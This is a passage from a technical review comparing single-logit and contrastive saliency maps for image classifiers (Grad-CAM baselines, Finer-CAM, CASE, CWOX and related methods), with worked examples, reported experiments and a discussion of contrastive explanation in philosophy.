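Wang and Wang compared the three baselines by eye, using a network fine-tuned on the 200 bird species. They show four pictures, with maps for the three most likely classes of each. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the comparison with a network they fine-tuned themselves and called the mean and standard maps "extremely similar". In both papers, the max maps of the two leading classes are negatives of each other. This follows from the definition of the max map, so it is not evidence about the network.

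The log-sum-exp maps, which Wang and Wang call weighted, differ visibly from the standard maps in both papers. Eriksson and colleagues describe them as similar to the max maps but more detailed, because they involve several rival classes at once. This could be useful for one kind of misclassified picture. In an example from the reproduction, the weighted map for the leading class strongly emphasized a few spots in the background, which suggests that the network may not have relied on the bird.

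Neither paper measured a distance between the maps, and a map's appearance depends on its colouring. Eriksson and colleagues could not make their pictures look like the originals. Their standard maps had much larger negative areas than positive ones, whereas Wang and Wang had described the opposite.

More importantly, both papers chose pictures for which the network gave several classes substantial probability. Every class in the original figure has a probability of at least 0.119, and the reproduction used only pictures whose third most likely class exceeded 0.1. Such pictures show what a difference map can do in these cases, but not how often it differs from the standard map. The ImageNet comparison used five pictures per class and did not filter them this way.

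Eriksson and colleagues also looked at pictures with a clear winner, where the second class has a probability below 0.1. They report that the weighted and standard maps look the same when the second probability is close to zero. To test this, they blurred everything except the positive regions of each map and measured the probability of the first class relative to the second. On pictures without a clear winner, this relative probability was 0.747 with the standard map and 0.858 with the weighted map. On pictures with a clear winner, it was 0.981 with the standard map and 0.979 with the weighted map.

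The near-equality in the second case is weak evidence that the maps agree, because the relative probability was already 0.985 before any blurring and could barely rise. When they kept only the negative regions, the first class still fell further with the weighted map (to 0.351) than with the standard map (to 0.442). On pictures where the network was hesitant, it fell to 0.271 and 0.428 respectively. The two maps seem to grow more alike, though not identical, as the network becomes surer.

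This is to be expected in networks with average pooling, where a Grad-CAM map splits the logit across positions. A class with a much lower logit therefore usually has a weaker map, and subtracting it changes the target's map less. For example, if the target has a logit of 20 and its map has the values 10, 6 and 4 in three regions, rescaling the map to the range 0 to 1 gives (1, 0.33, 0).

| Rival's logit | Rival's map | Difference | After ReLU and rescaling |
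|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 8, 7, 3 | 2, −1, 1 | (1, 0, 0.5) |
| 5 | 2, 2, 1 | 8, 4, 3 | (1, 0.2, 0) |

The strong rival reverses the order of the second and third regions, while the weak one leaves the map nearly as it was.

Real maps of competing classes often overlap this much. *CASE* (2025), which proposes another contrastive method, measures how much the brightest 5% of pixels overlap between the maps for a network's two highest-scoring classes. Grad-CAM often failed to distinguish the two classes, especially on ResNet and VGG. When the two maps are also about equally strong, subtracting one from the other leaves little except their small differences, which rescaling then magnifies.

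Eriksson and colleagues give two explanations. One is that pixel gradients grow with the logit. From a plot of 1,000 random ImageNet pictures, they estimate that a dominant class has a gradient three to four times as large as the others. If the target's gradient is 3.5 times as long as a rival's and at right angles to it, subtracting the rival's gradient turns it by 16°, compared with 45° if the two were equally long. In a ResNet, Grad-CAM's channel weights depend only on the class, so they cannot grow with the logit, but the feature maps can, as in the example above.

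Their other explanation is that false classes with similar probabilities cancel one another. This depends on how evenly the false classes share the remaining probability, so a confident prediction does not by itself bring their weights closer together. If the target has a probability of 0.99 and one false class has 0.009, that class still gets 90% of the weight given to false classes.

Two food pictures in the reproduction illustrate the effect of probability being shared evenly between classes. The network was a vision transformer, and the maps traced its attention from layer to layer. On a picture where pad thai and rice were about equally likely, the contrastive map was clearly more detailed than the standard one. On another, where one class was dominant and many others had probabilities around 0.05, the two maps looked similar. The number of classes cannot explain this difference, because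 both pictures went through the same network with the same 101 classes. However, two pictures chosen by eye are only weak evidence.

### Seven kinds of iris picture

Piland and colleagues remark that the false logits contribute more when there are many classes. They base this on a comparison with a smaller network, which sorts pictures for an iris scanner into seven classes that include real irises, printouts, patterned contact lenses and eyes photographed after death. With this network, they saw no significant difference between Grad-CAM and any of the three difference maps. On ImageNet, however, the three difference maps did not resemble one another.

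The iris study compared its maps by eye and did not report an MSE, although it had more than 80,000 test pictures. On ImageNet, the log-sum-exp MSE for ConvNeXt is 0.006, a root-mean-square difference of 0.08, which many viewers would probably overlook. The iris maps could therefore differ as much as those of ConvNeXt, which has 1,000 classes, and still look as similar as they did.

The two tasks also differ in many other ways. The iris network was trained on 1,351 pictures, while ImageNet has more than a million. Every iris picture is a close-up of a single object. The iris network was about 97% accurate, compared with roughly 75% to 80% for standard ImageNet networks, so its predictions were probably less uncertain. Half of the iris network's training objective was to produce maps that matched regions marked by people.

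Any of these could make the maps look alike. If most feature maps are strongest in the same part of the eye, every mixture of them peaks there, whatever the weights. The number of classes alone is an unlikely explanation, because in a simplex, going from seven classes to 1,000 adds less than 5° to the turn of the max baseline.

The map-matching objective raises a further problem because, as Setpal and Liu point out, a network can satisfy an objective of this kind by changing the maps of all classes together, which leaves its predictions unchanged. Such training could build up the component that the mean baseline removes. So even the similarity of the mean map, which one would expect in an ordinary network, cannot be assumed here.

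Setpal and Liu tested two older methods, GALS and EBL, that use maps during training to steer a network away from the background. On Waterbirds, which has two classes, both did better than ordinary training when birds appeared against unfamiliar backgrounds, with accuracies of 54% and 51% compared with 42%. On ImageNet, which has many classes, neither did better than ordinary training when the backgrounds were replaced, with GALS at 73.8% and both EBL and ordinary training at 74.8%. Setpal and Liu suspect that the methods didn't help on ImageNet because they used single-logit maps, since a two-class network with one output already gives a difference map.

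Their other results make this doubtful. The figures above are for maps with 7 × 7 positions. With 14 × 14 positions, GALS reached 75.2% and EBL 75.8% on the same ImageNet pictures, compared with 74.7% for ordinary training, even though there were still 1,000 classes and the maps still came from single logits. Map resolution seems to matter here, and may matter more than the false classes do.

### A benchmark on which the gap narrows

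BackX, the 2024 backdoor-based benchmark on which CAM-family methods did better with probabilities, shows the opposite trend. Its networks contain a planted cue, so we know which pixels should determine the prediction and can score a method by how well it finds them. The gap between explaining the logit and explaining the probability was wider on CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and GTSRB (43 classes) than on ImageNet (1,000 classes).

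The benchmark attributes this to the denominator of softmax, which sums over more classes on ImageNet. That explanation would work if a longer sum behaved more like a constant, because the probability would then be proportional to exp(y_t) and its map would match that of the logit. But a longer sum need not behave that way. The gradient of its logarithm is Σ_j p_j g_j, and the probabilities add up to 1 however many classes there are. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.9, one rival has 0.09, and the other 998 classes share the remaining 0.01. Two terms then make up 99% of the denominator, as they might in a network with ten classes.

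The ImageNet comparison by Piland and colleagues shows that the softmax denominator still affects saliency maps at 1,000 classes. Explaining the probability gives the log-sum-exp map, so the log-sum-exp row for Grad-CAM in the table measures the gap between logit maps and probability maps. On three of the four networks, the root-mean-square gap is 0.25 to 0.29.

Both findings can be true, because BackX compares the maps' scores, not the maps themselves. If the cue covers four positions, one map may highlight the left two and another the right two. A score that counts the highlighted cue positions would be the same for both, even though the maps don't overlap. A planted cue may also make the maps more alike. If its features raise one class's logit and hardly any other, subtracting the other classes leaves the cue as bright as before.

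The three datasets differ in number of classes, image size and how confident a trained network usually is. Networks for small photographs and road signs are often almost certain of their answers, which saturates the softmax. With integrated gradients and similar methods, this saturation can make probability maps differ from logit maps even if the false classes have no effect. The gap may therefore narrow on ImageNet because there is less saturation, not because there are more classes.

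### Changing the classes but not the network

A cleaner experiment would keep one network and vary only the list of classes. This takes no retraining, since one can leave out a class by ignoring its logit. Wang and Wang mention that their method works with any subset of classes, but they did not vary the number of classes, and nobody else seems to have published such a test. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025) compare attributions across several classes and report that this improves the benchmark scores of 18 methods on seven architectures by up to a factor of two. Like the BackX results, these scores do not measure how far the maps moved.

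Shortening the list of classes in two different ways would separate the effect of their number from the effect of their closeness. One way is to keep the target and six rivals picked at random from the 999 in ImageNet. The strongest rival would be among them only 0.6% of the time, or 20% of the time with 199 rivals. The max baseline would then usually compare the target with a weaker and less similar class, so its map should move closer to the standard one.

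The alternative is to keep the six false classes with the largest logits, which again leaves seven classes in total. The max map would not change, because the strongest false class is still included. The log-sum-exp map would change little if those six already had most of the weight. The mean map would probably move away from the standard map, because the contributions of six classes similar to the target would not cancel as those of 999 assorted classes do. The false classes would then affect the mean map more with seven classes than with 1,000.

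## Choosing which classes to compare with

*Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes a photograph of string instruments to which a ResNet-50 assigns probabilities of 0.839 for cello, 0.081 for acoustic guitar, 0.036 for banjo, 0.021 for violin and 0.008 for electric guitar. Cello and violin are competing labels for one object in the photograph, and the other three are competing labels for another. The max baseline would compare cello with acoustic guitar, and the log-sum-exp baseline would give acoustic guitar 50% of the weight and violin only 13%, so both maps would mostly show where the cello is. To find out why the network didn't label the cello a violin, one has to choose violin as the comparison class.

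### Three ways to pick the rivals

Finer-CAM picks new rivals for every picture. Zhang and colleagues compare the target with the three most similar classes, and test the network's second, third and fourth predictions in this role. For each rival d they compute Grad-CAM's channel weights from y_t − γy_d, where γ sets the strength of the comparison and is 0.6 by default. They then average the three weighted sums of feature maps and apply the ReLU. Because gradients are linear, this is the same as one Grad-CAM map of

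y_t − 0.6 · (y_a + y_b + y_c)/3,

where a, b and c are the three rivals. In the cello picture, acoustic guitar, banjo and violin would each get a weight of 0.2.

The number of rivals stays at three however many classes the network has, so a new class can change the map only if it enters the top three. For example, if a larger label set split "acoustic guitar" into several types, guitars might take all three places and replace the violin.

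*CASE* picks each class's rivals from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network mistakes each class for each other class on held-out pictures. The rivals of "cello" are the k classes that the network most often confuses with it, and k = 3 was enough in practice. Every cello picture gets the same rivals, so this rule can miss an unusual rival in a particular scene.

The counts also get smaller as classes are added, unless the number of pictures grows much faster. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures per class, and a network with 80% accuracy gets about ten of each 50 wrong. If those ten errors are spread over six or seven classes, which class ranks as the third rival may depend on one or two pictures.

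Xie and colleagues group the classes beforehand. Their method, contrastive whole-output explanation (CWOX), runs the classifier on the training pictures and records the top classes for each. An algorithm for finding topics in text then treats each list as a short document and builds a tree in which labels that often occur together are close. Some groups contain lookalikes, such as hare and wood rabbit, while others contain things that share a scene, such as computer mouse and keyboard. Screwdriver and syringe are close in this tree, although they are far apart in WordNet, the dictionary-like hierarchy behind ImageNet's classes.

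For a new picture, CWOX takes the top five classes, or fewer if they already cover 95% of the probability, and splits them by group. The cello picture gives {cello, violin} and {acoustic guitar, banjo, electric guitar}. The method then works in two stages:

- It treats each group as one class, whose probability is the sum of its members' probabilities and whose logit is log Σ exp(y_j). It subtracts the map of all the other groups from the map of this one and sets negative values to zero.
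- Within each group, it subtracts the map of the other members from the map of each class, but only inside the region that the first stage highlighted.

In the example, the first stage separates the two objects. The second stage highlights the bottom of the body for "cello" and the middle of the strings for "violin".

CWOX considers at most five classes, so adding classes to the network does not lengthen the explanation. With finely divided labels, though, all five may belong to one group. The top five classes for a picture of a terrier could all be terriers, which would leave only the second kind of comparison, between classes in the same group.

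*DiffCAM Data Driven Saliency Maps by Capturing Feature Differences* (Li, 2025) compares an example with a chosen reference group of examples instead of with rival classes, and looks for the direction that best represents the difference between the two.

### How much of the rival to subtract

The table shows what γ does in the earlier network with the tabby, tiger and truck, using the tiger as the only rival. It lists the channel weights in the order fur, markings, wheels, and the map values for the body, face and background.

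| Map for "tabby" | Channel weights | After ReLU and normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 (single-logit) | (2, 1, −2) | (1, 0.67, 0) |
| γ = 0.6 (Finer-CAM's default) | (0.8, 1.6, −0.8) | (0.6, 1, 0) |
| CASE | (0.44, 1.78, −0.44) | (0.33, 1, 0) |
| γ = 1 (difference logit) | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| γ = 2 | (−2, 3, 2) | (0, 1, 0.5) |

At γ = 0.6 the map still shows the whole animal but peaks on the face. Zhang and colleagues present this as an advantage, since a user can choose between the outline of the object and its fine details. They also tried γ = 2 and found that the highlighted areas shrank further towards subtle details. In the tabby network, however, γ = 2 highlights the wheel in the background as evidence for a tabby, because the wheel lowers the doubled tiger logit more than the tabby logit.

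When γ is below 1, a shift common to all classes no longer cancels completely. Adding 3 to the fur weight of every class changes no probabilities, but it changes the Finer-CAM map from (0.6, 1, 0) to (1, 0.87, 0), which moves the peak back to the body. This may happen in practice, because Zhang and colleagues trained their last layers with Adam, which can leave a shared component in the class vectors.

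*CASE* sets the amount by projection. It averages the gradients of the k rivals into one vector ḡ, and then removes from the target's gradient the part that lies along ḡ:

g_t − (g_t · ḡ / |ḡ|²) ḡ.

The method weights the feature maps by the result and then applies a ReLU. With a single rival, this is Finer-CAM with γ = g_t · ḡ / |ḡ|², which is 7/9 for the tabby and the tiger. Their class vectors are equally long, so γ is the cosine between them. The method therefore subtracts nearly all of a close rival's vector, while an unrelated rival leaves the map unchanged.

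The rule works badly when the rival's vector points away from the target's. For the tabby and the truck, the factor is −0.5, so subtracting the projection adds half the truck's vector and leaves channel weights of (0, 1, 0). The fur disappears from the map, although it is the network's best evidence that the animal is not a truck. In a two-class network whose class vectors sum to zero, the rival's vector is the exact negative of the target's, so the CASE map is blank.

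With three rivals, a regular simplex of four classes gives the same blank map. With seven classes, the channel weights turn by 21° from the single-logit weights, and with 1,000 by only 0.1°, so in this idealised case more classes bring CASE closer to the single-logit map. Real confusion matrices mostly select similar classes, for which the cosine is likely to be positive. The method therefore probably avoids the worst of this problem on ImageNet, but it might not on a task with a few dissimilar classes.

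CWOX subtracts finished maps. With Grad-CAM this is not the same as subtracting the weights, because the ReLU has already set each map's negative values to zero. Zhang and colleagues got noisy pictures when they subtracted finished maps and clean backgrounds when they subtracted the weights. If each comparison is made before the ReLU, it hardly matters whether the comparisons are averaged before or after it. With three comparisons, their main score was 0.192 when they averaged before the ReLU and 0.191 when they averaged after.

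Xie and colleagues also use RISE, which hides random parts of the picture and averages the masks, weighting each by the network's score for what remains visible. RISE has no ReLU, so subtracting the maps for two classes gives exactly the RISE map of the difference between their scores.

### Does the choice of rival matter?

Zhang and colleagues tested different rivals on Birds-525, a collection of 525 bird species. They masked the 5% of pixels with the highest values in a map and measured the relative confidence drop,

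(p_t − p_t*) − (p_d − p_d*),

where d is the class most similar to the target and the asterisk marks probabilities after masking. A high value means that the masked pixels supported the target more than its closest competitor.

| Compared with | Relative confidence drop |
|---|---|
| No rival (Grad-CAM) | 0.174 |
| Second prediction | 0.198 |
| Third prediction | 0.178 |
| Fourth prediction | 0.174 |
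| Average of the three | 0.192 |

Almost all the gain comes from comparing with the second prediction, and the fourth adds nothing. The paper acknowledges that this is partly because comparing with the second prediction directly optimises the quantity being measured. Still, the averaged map scores higher than 0.183, the mean of the three separate results, so combining the comparisons does more than dilute the best one. As γ increases from 0, the relative drop rises quickly, peaks at γ = 0.8 and then declines slightly. The choice of γ = 0.6 was also based on the drop in the target's own probability.

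The same measurements on five datasets provide a rough check of whether rival classes matter more when there are more classes. All five datasets include classes that look alike, such as types of aircraft, cars or fish.

| Dataset | Classes | Grad-CAM | Finer-CAM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 70 | 0.097 | 0.113 | 16% |
| Cars | 196 | 0.055 | 0.060 | 9% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 200 | 0.101 | 0.112 | 11% |
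| FishVista | 414 | 0.177 | 0.193 | 9% |
| Birds-525 | 525 | 0.174 | 0.192 | 10% |

The gain does not grow with the number of classes, and the dataset with the fewest classes has the largest gain. The datasets differ in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence, but it is consistent with a method that always uses three rival classes.

Zhang and colleagues also say that Finer-CAM doesn't help much when the network's prediction is wrong, and that it may fall back to the ordinary map when the target looks unlike every other class. The angle formula gives a similar result for the second case, with three unrelated rivals at γ = 0.6 turning the channel weights by only 19°.

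Xie and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the choice of comparison classes can matter more than subtraction itself. They explained the top classes of 10,000 ImageNet pictures, deleted each map's most salient pixels, and measured the fall in p_c(1 − p_R), where p_c is the probability of the class and p_R that of the other classes in its group. The score included a penalty for highlighting too many pixels. For Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50, separate single-class maps scored 0.068, subtracting the map of all the other top classes at once scored 0.070, and the two-stage comparison scored 0.082. This measure also favours the proposed method, because p_R covers the same classes that the second stage uses for comparison.

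Their user study does not have this problem. They showed 120 students pairs of maps for two easily confused labels and asked which map belonged to which label. Half were postgraduates who had worked with image classifiers, and half were first-year undergraduates who had not. With single-class maps, the postgraduates were right 45% of the time and the undergraduates 40%, which is no better than guessing. With the two-stage maps, the figures were 83% and 75%. An older contrastive method, which multiplies the target's map by the inverse of the rivals' map, gave 57% and 51%. One picture was easy to match because the two-stage map for "ambulance" highlighted a red cross and the map for "police van" did not.

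*CASE* tests the same ability without people. For 1,000 correctly classified pictures per network and dataset, it takes the 5% of pixels with the highest values in each of the maps for the first and second predictions, and computes the share of these pixels that the two maps have in common. It then tests whether the median share is below one half. The table gives the p-values for four ImageNet networks. A small value indicates that the maps of the two classes usually differ.

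| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

CASE is the only method that passes on all four networks, but the p-values do not measure how much the maps differ. With 1,000 pictures, a median overlap slightly below one half could produce a very small p-value. A method that contrasts the two classes directly can also pass the test easily. For example, the max maps of the two leading classes cannot overlap in their bright parts, because they are opposites before the ReLU. Two maps of random noise would also pass, because they would share only about 5% of their brightest pixels.

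The results in the DenseNet column depend on which layer the maps come from, which in the first test was the last convolution. When the maps came from the normalisation layer just before pooling, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ failed with p-values of 1, while CASE and Score-CAM still passed. *CASE* attributes the good results at the convolution to its sparse, selective features, with fewer than 20 active channels per class. A simpler reason for the low count is that, in the standard DenseNet-201, this convolution outputs only 32 of the 1,920 features that reach the classifier. Maps from it therefore leave out most of the features the logits depend on.

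CASE did not differ significantly from Grad-CAM on any of the four networks in how much deleting the highlighted pixels lowered the prediction's confidence.

### Competition for every pixel

The methods above choose a few comparison classes for the whole image. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, instead compare the target with every other class at each pixel. They first compute an input × gradient map for each class. They keep a positive target score unchanged only if no other class has a higher score at that pixel, and a negative one only if no other class has a lower score. They set all other pixels to zero.

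Comparing a pixel's scores for different classes makes sense only if the scores are on the same scale. In a ReLU network without bias terms, a class's input × gradient scores add up to its logit, so each score can be read as the pixel's contribution to that logit. In VGG-19, which has bias terms, Gupta and Arora found that the sum still increases roughly linearly with the logit.

With more labels, each pixel is less likely to stay in the saliency map. Gupta and Arora reason that if the gradients are random, each of k labels is equally likely to have the highest score, so a pixel is kept with probability 1/k. Their rule also keeps a pixel when the target label has the lowest score, which raises the probability to about 2/k when k is large. In a trained network, the predicted class's gradient tends to be larger, so that class is more likely to have the highest or lowest score. The table assumes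 independent Gaussian scores and takes the factor of 3.5 from the middle of the range that Eriksson and colleagues estimated for dominant classes on ImageNet.

| Labels | Surviving pixels, equal gradients | Surviving pixels, target's gradient 3.5 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 91% |
| 10 | 20% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 36% |

The middle column explains why the method does well on the test in the paper's title. The test replaces trained weights with random ones, which should change a good saliency map. When Gupta and Arora randomised any one layer of a VGG-19 with 1,000 classes, ordinary input × gradient maps still showed the outline of a bird, while the competitive maps went almost blank. By the same reasoning, with two classes three quarters of the pixels would remain and the outline would probably still be visible. Passing the test therefore depends partly on having many classes.

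Gupta and Arora give two reasons why competition does not also wipe out the maps of trained networks. The first is that the predicted class usually has a logit two or four times as large as the others, which by the sum rule gives it more votes. The second is that each label's votes are concentrated, so if every label relies on 20% of the pixels, two labels compete on only 4% of them. The second reason is weak for large label sets, because with 1,000 labels relying on independent sets of pixels, each of the target's important pixels would have about 200 competitors. The maps must therefore survive mainly because of the target's larger scores.

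Adding a class to this contest can remove pixels from the target's map but never add any. A class with a probability of one in a million can remove a pixel as easily as the strongest rival can, whereas the max and log-sum-exp baselines would ignore it. The rule also either keeps a score in full or sets it to 0. In the tabby network, the body has a score of 6 for "tabby". If the tiger's fur weight rose from 1.9 to 2.1, the tiger's score for the body would rise from 5.7 to 6.3, and the body's value in the tabby map would drop from 6 to 0. The max difference would change only from 0.3 to −0.3.

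Adding the same number to every class's score at a pixel doesn't change the ranking of the classes, but it can change the result. If the scores are 3, 2 and 1, the first class wins. Subtracting 4 from each gives −1, −2 and −3, and the first class now loses because its score is negative but not the lowest. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it needs one backward pass per class. Piland and colleagues measured 50 milliseconds per map for Grad-CAM. At that speed, 1,000 passes run one after another would take 50 seconds.

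Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023), in *A matter of attitude*, apply much the same comparison to plain gradients. A pixel is active if the target's gradient there is the largest of all the classes, so brightening the pixel favours the target over every other class. It is inactive if the target's gradient is the smallest. In their tests with ten classes, about half of the pixels in these maps were non-zero. With independent random gradients, 27% would be, since a pixel counts if any of its three colour channels meets the condition.

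They compared these maps with simpler ones that keep only the positive or only the negative gradients of the target and ignore the other classes. They blackened pixels in order of importance and measured how often the prediction stayed the same, so a lower area under the curve is better. For a pretrained ResNet-18, the area was 0.28 with the usual absolute gradients, 0.24 with active pixels and 0.21 with positive gradients alone. Across six combinations of network and dataset, the active maps tied with the positive-gradient maps twice and did worse in the other four. The improvement over ordinary saliency maps seems to come from keeping the sign of the gradient, and comparing with the other classes adds nothing measurable here.

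### Keeping what a few classes share

A cat's fur says nothing about whether the animal is a tabby or a lynx, but it does rule out a teapot. Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps*, object that methods based on subtraction lose such shared features. That paper is the first version of *Hidden in Plain Sight*, which appeared in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Its remedy is a softer contest:

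- Choose a set K of classes and compute a saliency map H_k for each.
- At each pixel, apply a softmax across the maps, M_t = exp(H_t/0.1) / Σ_k exp(H_k/0.1), so that M_t is the target's share of the pixel.
- Multiply H_t by M_t, and set the pixel to zero unless M_t exceeds the equal share 1/|K| by more than 0.01.

Several classes can keep the same pixel this way if enough of the others have low scores there. Suppose tabby and lynx have equal scores at a pixel and every other class scores 0. The table gives the tabby's final value for a strong pixel and a faint one.

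| Classes in K | Both scores 0.8 | Both scores 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tabby and lynx | 0 | 0 |
| 10, including both | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1,000, including both | 0.34 | 0 |

With only the two cats in K, each gets half of the pixel, and the shared feature disappears as it would under subtraction. Adding eight classes that lack the feature brings it back. Adding 990 more dims the feature and erases the faint pixel, because even a class with a score of 0 adds exp(0) = 1 to the denominator. Under Gupta and Arora's rule a single irrelevant class can remove a pixel, whereas here it takes many to hide weak evidence.

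Walter and colleagues propose three ways of choosing K. A user can name the classes, for example the subtypes of a disease. Alternatively, K can contain the k most probable classes and the least probable one. Judging by the table, including the least probable class is useful because it may be the only one without a feature that all the probable classes share. The third option is to compare only the most and least probable classes. In the tabby picture, K would then contain tabby and teapot, and the fur would stay in the map because lynx is left out.

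Their objection to subtraction applies fully only when the rival that shares the feature gets all the weight. At a pixel where tabby and lynx both score 0.8, subtracting the lynx score leaves 0. Subtracting the mean of nine rivals, where the other eight score 0, leaves 0.71. Finer-CAM with the lynx as one of its three rivals leaves 0.64 if the other two score 0.

In the 2026 version, Walter and colleagues attribute unspecific maps mainly to the use of single logits and report the gains of up to a factor of two mentioned earlier. The 2025 version contains a more detailed test on grids of four unrelated ImageNet pictures, where the map for one picture's class should fall on that picture's quarter of the grid. For Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50, the share of the map in the correct quarter rose from 0.72 to 0.91. On MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with outlined objects, the share on the correct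 object rose only from 0.15 to 0.18. In both tests, K contained only the classes known to be in the picture, so the figures do not show how well the method works when K has to be chosen automatically or contains all 1,000 classes.

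## Do difference maps explain the decision better?

Someone who asks why a network labelled a bird "Blue Grosbeak" may want to know why that class scored high or why it scored higher than "Grandala". A single-logit map shows what raises the class's score, such as the blue body, while a difference map shows what separates the two classes, such as the wing colour. Anyone comparing the two maps to see which is better therefore has to decide first what the map should explain.

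### Causes that make a difference

Philosophers studied this distinction before saliency maps existed. Peter Lipton's 1990 paper *Contrastive Explanation* starts from the view that we explain an event by giving its causes. But every event has many causes, and most of them explain it poorly. Lipton observes in *Making a Difference* that oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it.

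He argues that the right cause to cite depends on what the questioner is comparing the event with, which he calls the foil. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year but had none last year. If the question is why India has a famine when other countries with the same drought don't, the explanation may be that its government stored too little food. A cause explains why one thing happened rather than another only if it made a difference between them, so a cause they share can't be the explanation.

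Miller (2018) applies this idea to image classifiers in *Contrastive Explanation*. If someone asks why a picture shows a crow, one can point to the beak, feathers, wings and feet. If they ask why it shows a crow rather than a magpie, one has to point to the colour, because a magpie has the other features too. A difference map also favours features that distinguish the two classes, but it can keep shared features at a reduced value. For example, a feature that adds 6 to the crow logit and 5 to the magpie logit has a value of 1 in the map.

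Miller also recounts Dennis Temple's objection that "Why P rather than Q?" only means "Why P and not Q?" Lipton replied that answering Temple's version would require a full explanation of why P happened and another of why Q did not, which is more than the questioner wants. For saliency maps, Temple's version would mean showing the crow map and the magpie map side by side. Viewers would then have to find the difference by eye, which is unreliable if each map is rescaled separately.

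Wang and Wang cite this literature for the view that people who ask about a classification implicitly want to know why the network did not choose the other classes. Philosophers disagree about whether explanation works this way. In *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, Shan describes one camp that holds that all scientific explanations are contrastive, another that holds that none genuinely are, and a third that thinks the dispute is only about words.

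Even if every question has a foil, the difference map may use a different one. Lipton finds the general question "Why E rather than not-E?" awkward, because it is unclear what would have been different if E had not happened. For a classifier, "not tabby" can come about in C − 1 ways, and the baseline has to weight each of them. The log-sum-exp baseline takes these weights from the network's probabilities. But according to Miller, people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them, and the foil is what they expected. When a network confidently mislabels a picture, the class the user expected may have a tiny probability, so it has little or no effect on the max and log-sum-exp baselines. Eriksson and colleagues suggest comparing the wrong label with the correct one in such cases.

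### When shared evidence matters

Evidence that a class shares with its closest rivals can still be essential to the prediction. Suppose a network has 1,000 classes, 60 of them birds. A bird's body adds 5 to the logit of every bird class, and a wing marking adds another 5 to the target alone. All other contributions are zero. The target has a probability of 0.69. Without the wing marking, the probability falls to 0.02 because the target ties with the 59 other bird classes. Without the body, it falls to 0.13 because the target's lead over the 940 non-bird classes shrinks from 10 to 5.

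The body's value in an input × gradient map depends on the baseline. It is 5 in the single-logit map, 4.7 with the mean baseline, 0.5 with log-sum-exp and 0 with max. Removing the body lowers the log-odds by 2.7, so the single-logit map overstates its effect and the log-sum-exp map understates it. The log-sum-exp value is too low because the weights on the rival classes are calculated from the full image, where the other birds have 90% of the weight. As the body fades, weight shifts to the non-bird classes, and the body has a larger effect on the log-odds.

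If the same network had only the 60 bird classes, the body would add 5 to every logit, so the target's probability would be 0.72 with or without it. Whether a map should keep the shared evidence therefore depends on how varied the classes are, not how many there are. In a network for 200 bird species, features common to all birds don't affect the prediction, but a body can still matter if its colour or shape fits some species better than others.

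Wang and Wang conclude that logit maps are better at locating the object and probability maps at bringing out the contrast among classes, so the choice should depend on the purpose. People tend to prefer the map that looks right, but Wang and Wang warn against judging a map by how well it covers the object, because the network may have relied on something else in the picture.

### Following the gradient

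Wang and Wang tested four gradients on nine networks, using the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. One was the gradient of the target logit, and the other three were gradients of the difference between that logit and the mean, max and log-sum-exp baselines. For each gradient, they moved every pixel slightly up or down, following the gradient's sign, in 1, 2 or 10 steps. They recorded how much the target's logit, its probability and the network's accuracy changed.

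The log-sum-exp gradient raised the probability and the accuracy most on all nine networks. These two measures rose together, but the change in the target logit did not track them.

Eriksson and colleagues repeated the experiment and found the same pattern. The max and log-sum-exp gradients raised probability and accuracy, while the single-logit and mean gradients raised the target logit. The exact figures differed, probably because the networks had different weights.

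They also had to correct the original description. The paper gave the largest permitted change per pixel as 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, but Wang and Wang confirmed that they had used 0.003, which is still less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The corrected equations recompute the gradient at every step, whereas the printed ones always took it at the unaltered picture.

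The printed equations also swapped the maximum and the minimum in the limits, which allowed most pixels to take any value from 0 to 1. This second error would have had little effect, because the steps add up to no more than the permitted change. Only pixels close to black or white could have gone outside the valid range.

The outcome of this test is largely a matter of calculus. If no pixel may change by more than ε, following the sign of the gradient of a score S raises S by about

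ε · Σ_i |∂S/∂x_i|,

and no other permitted change raises it more, as long as ε is small enough for the first-order approximation to hold. The log-sum-exp gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the probability, so following it raises the probability most. By the same reasoning, following the single-logit gradient raises the logit most.

Suppose a picture has two pixels and only one rival class matters. The target's gradient is (3, 1) and the rival's is (2, 4), so their difference is (1, −3). The table shows the effect of changing each pixel's value by 0.1.

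| Gradient followed | Pixel changes | Target logit | Rival logit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target logit | +0.1, +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Difference logit | +0.1, −0.1 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.4 |

Following the target's own gradient raises the target's logit twice as much as following the difference gradient, yet the target becomes less probable. This is a good reason to follow the difference gradient when the aim is to change a prediction. It is weaker evidence about which map explains the prediction better, because each gradient does better on the score it was computed from.

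The accuracy results are a little more informative. In the original experiment, the log-sum-exp gradient raised accuracy more than the max gradient did, even though the prediction changes only when the target class overtakes its strongest rival. This may be because the log-sum-exp gradient also keeps the other rivals' logits down.

### Keeping only the highlighted regions

For their second test, Wang and Wang fine-tuned VGG-16 on five datasets of classes that look alike. They ran the blurring test that Eriksson and colleagues later repeated, which keeps a map's positive regions sharp and measures the relative probability of the top class,

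exp(y_1) / (exp(y_1) + exp(y_2)),

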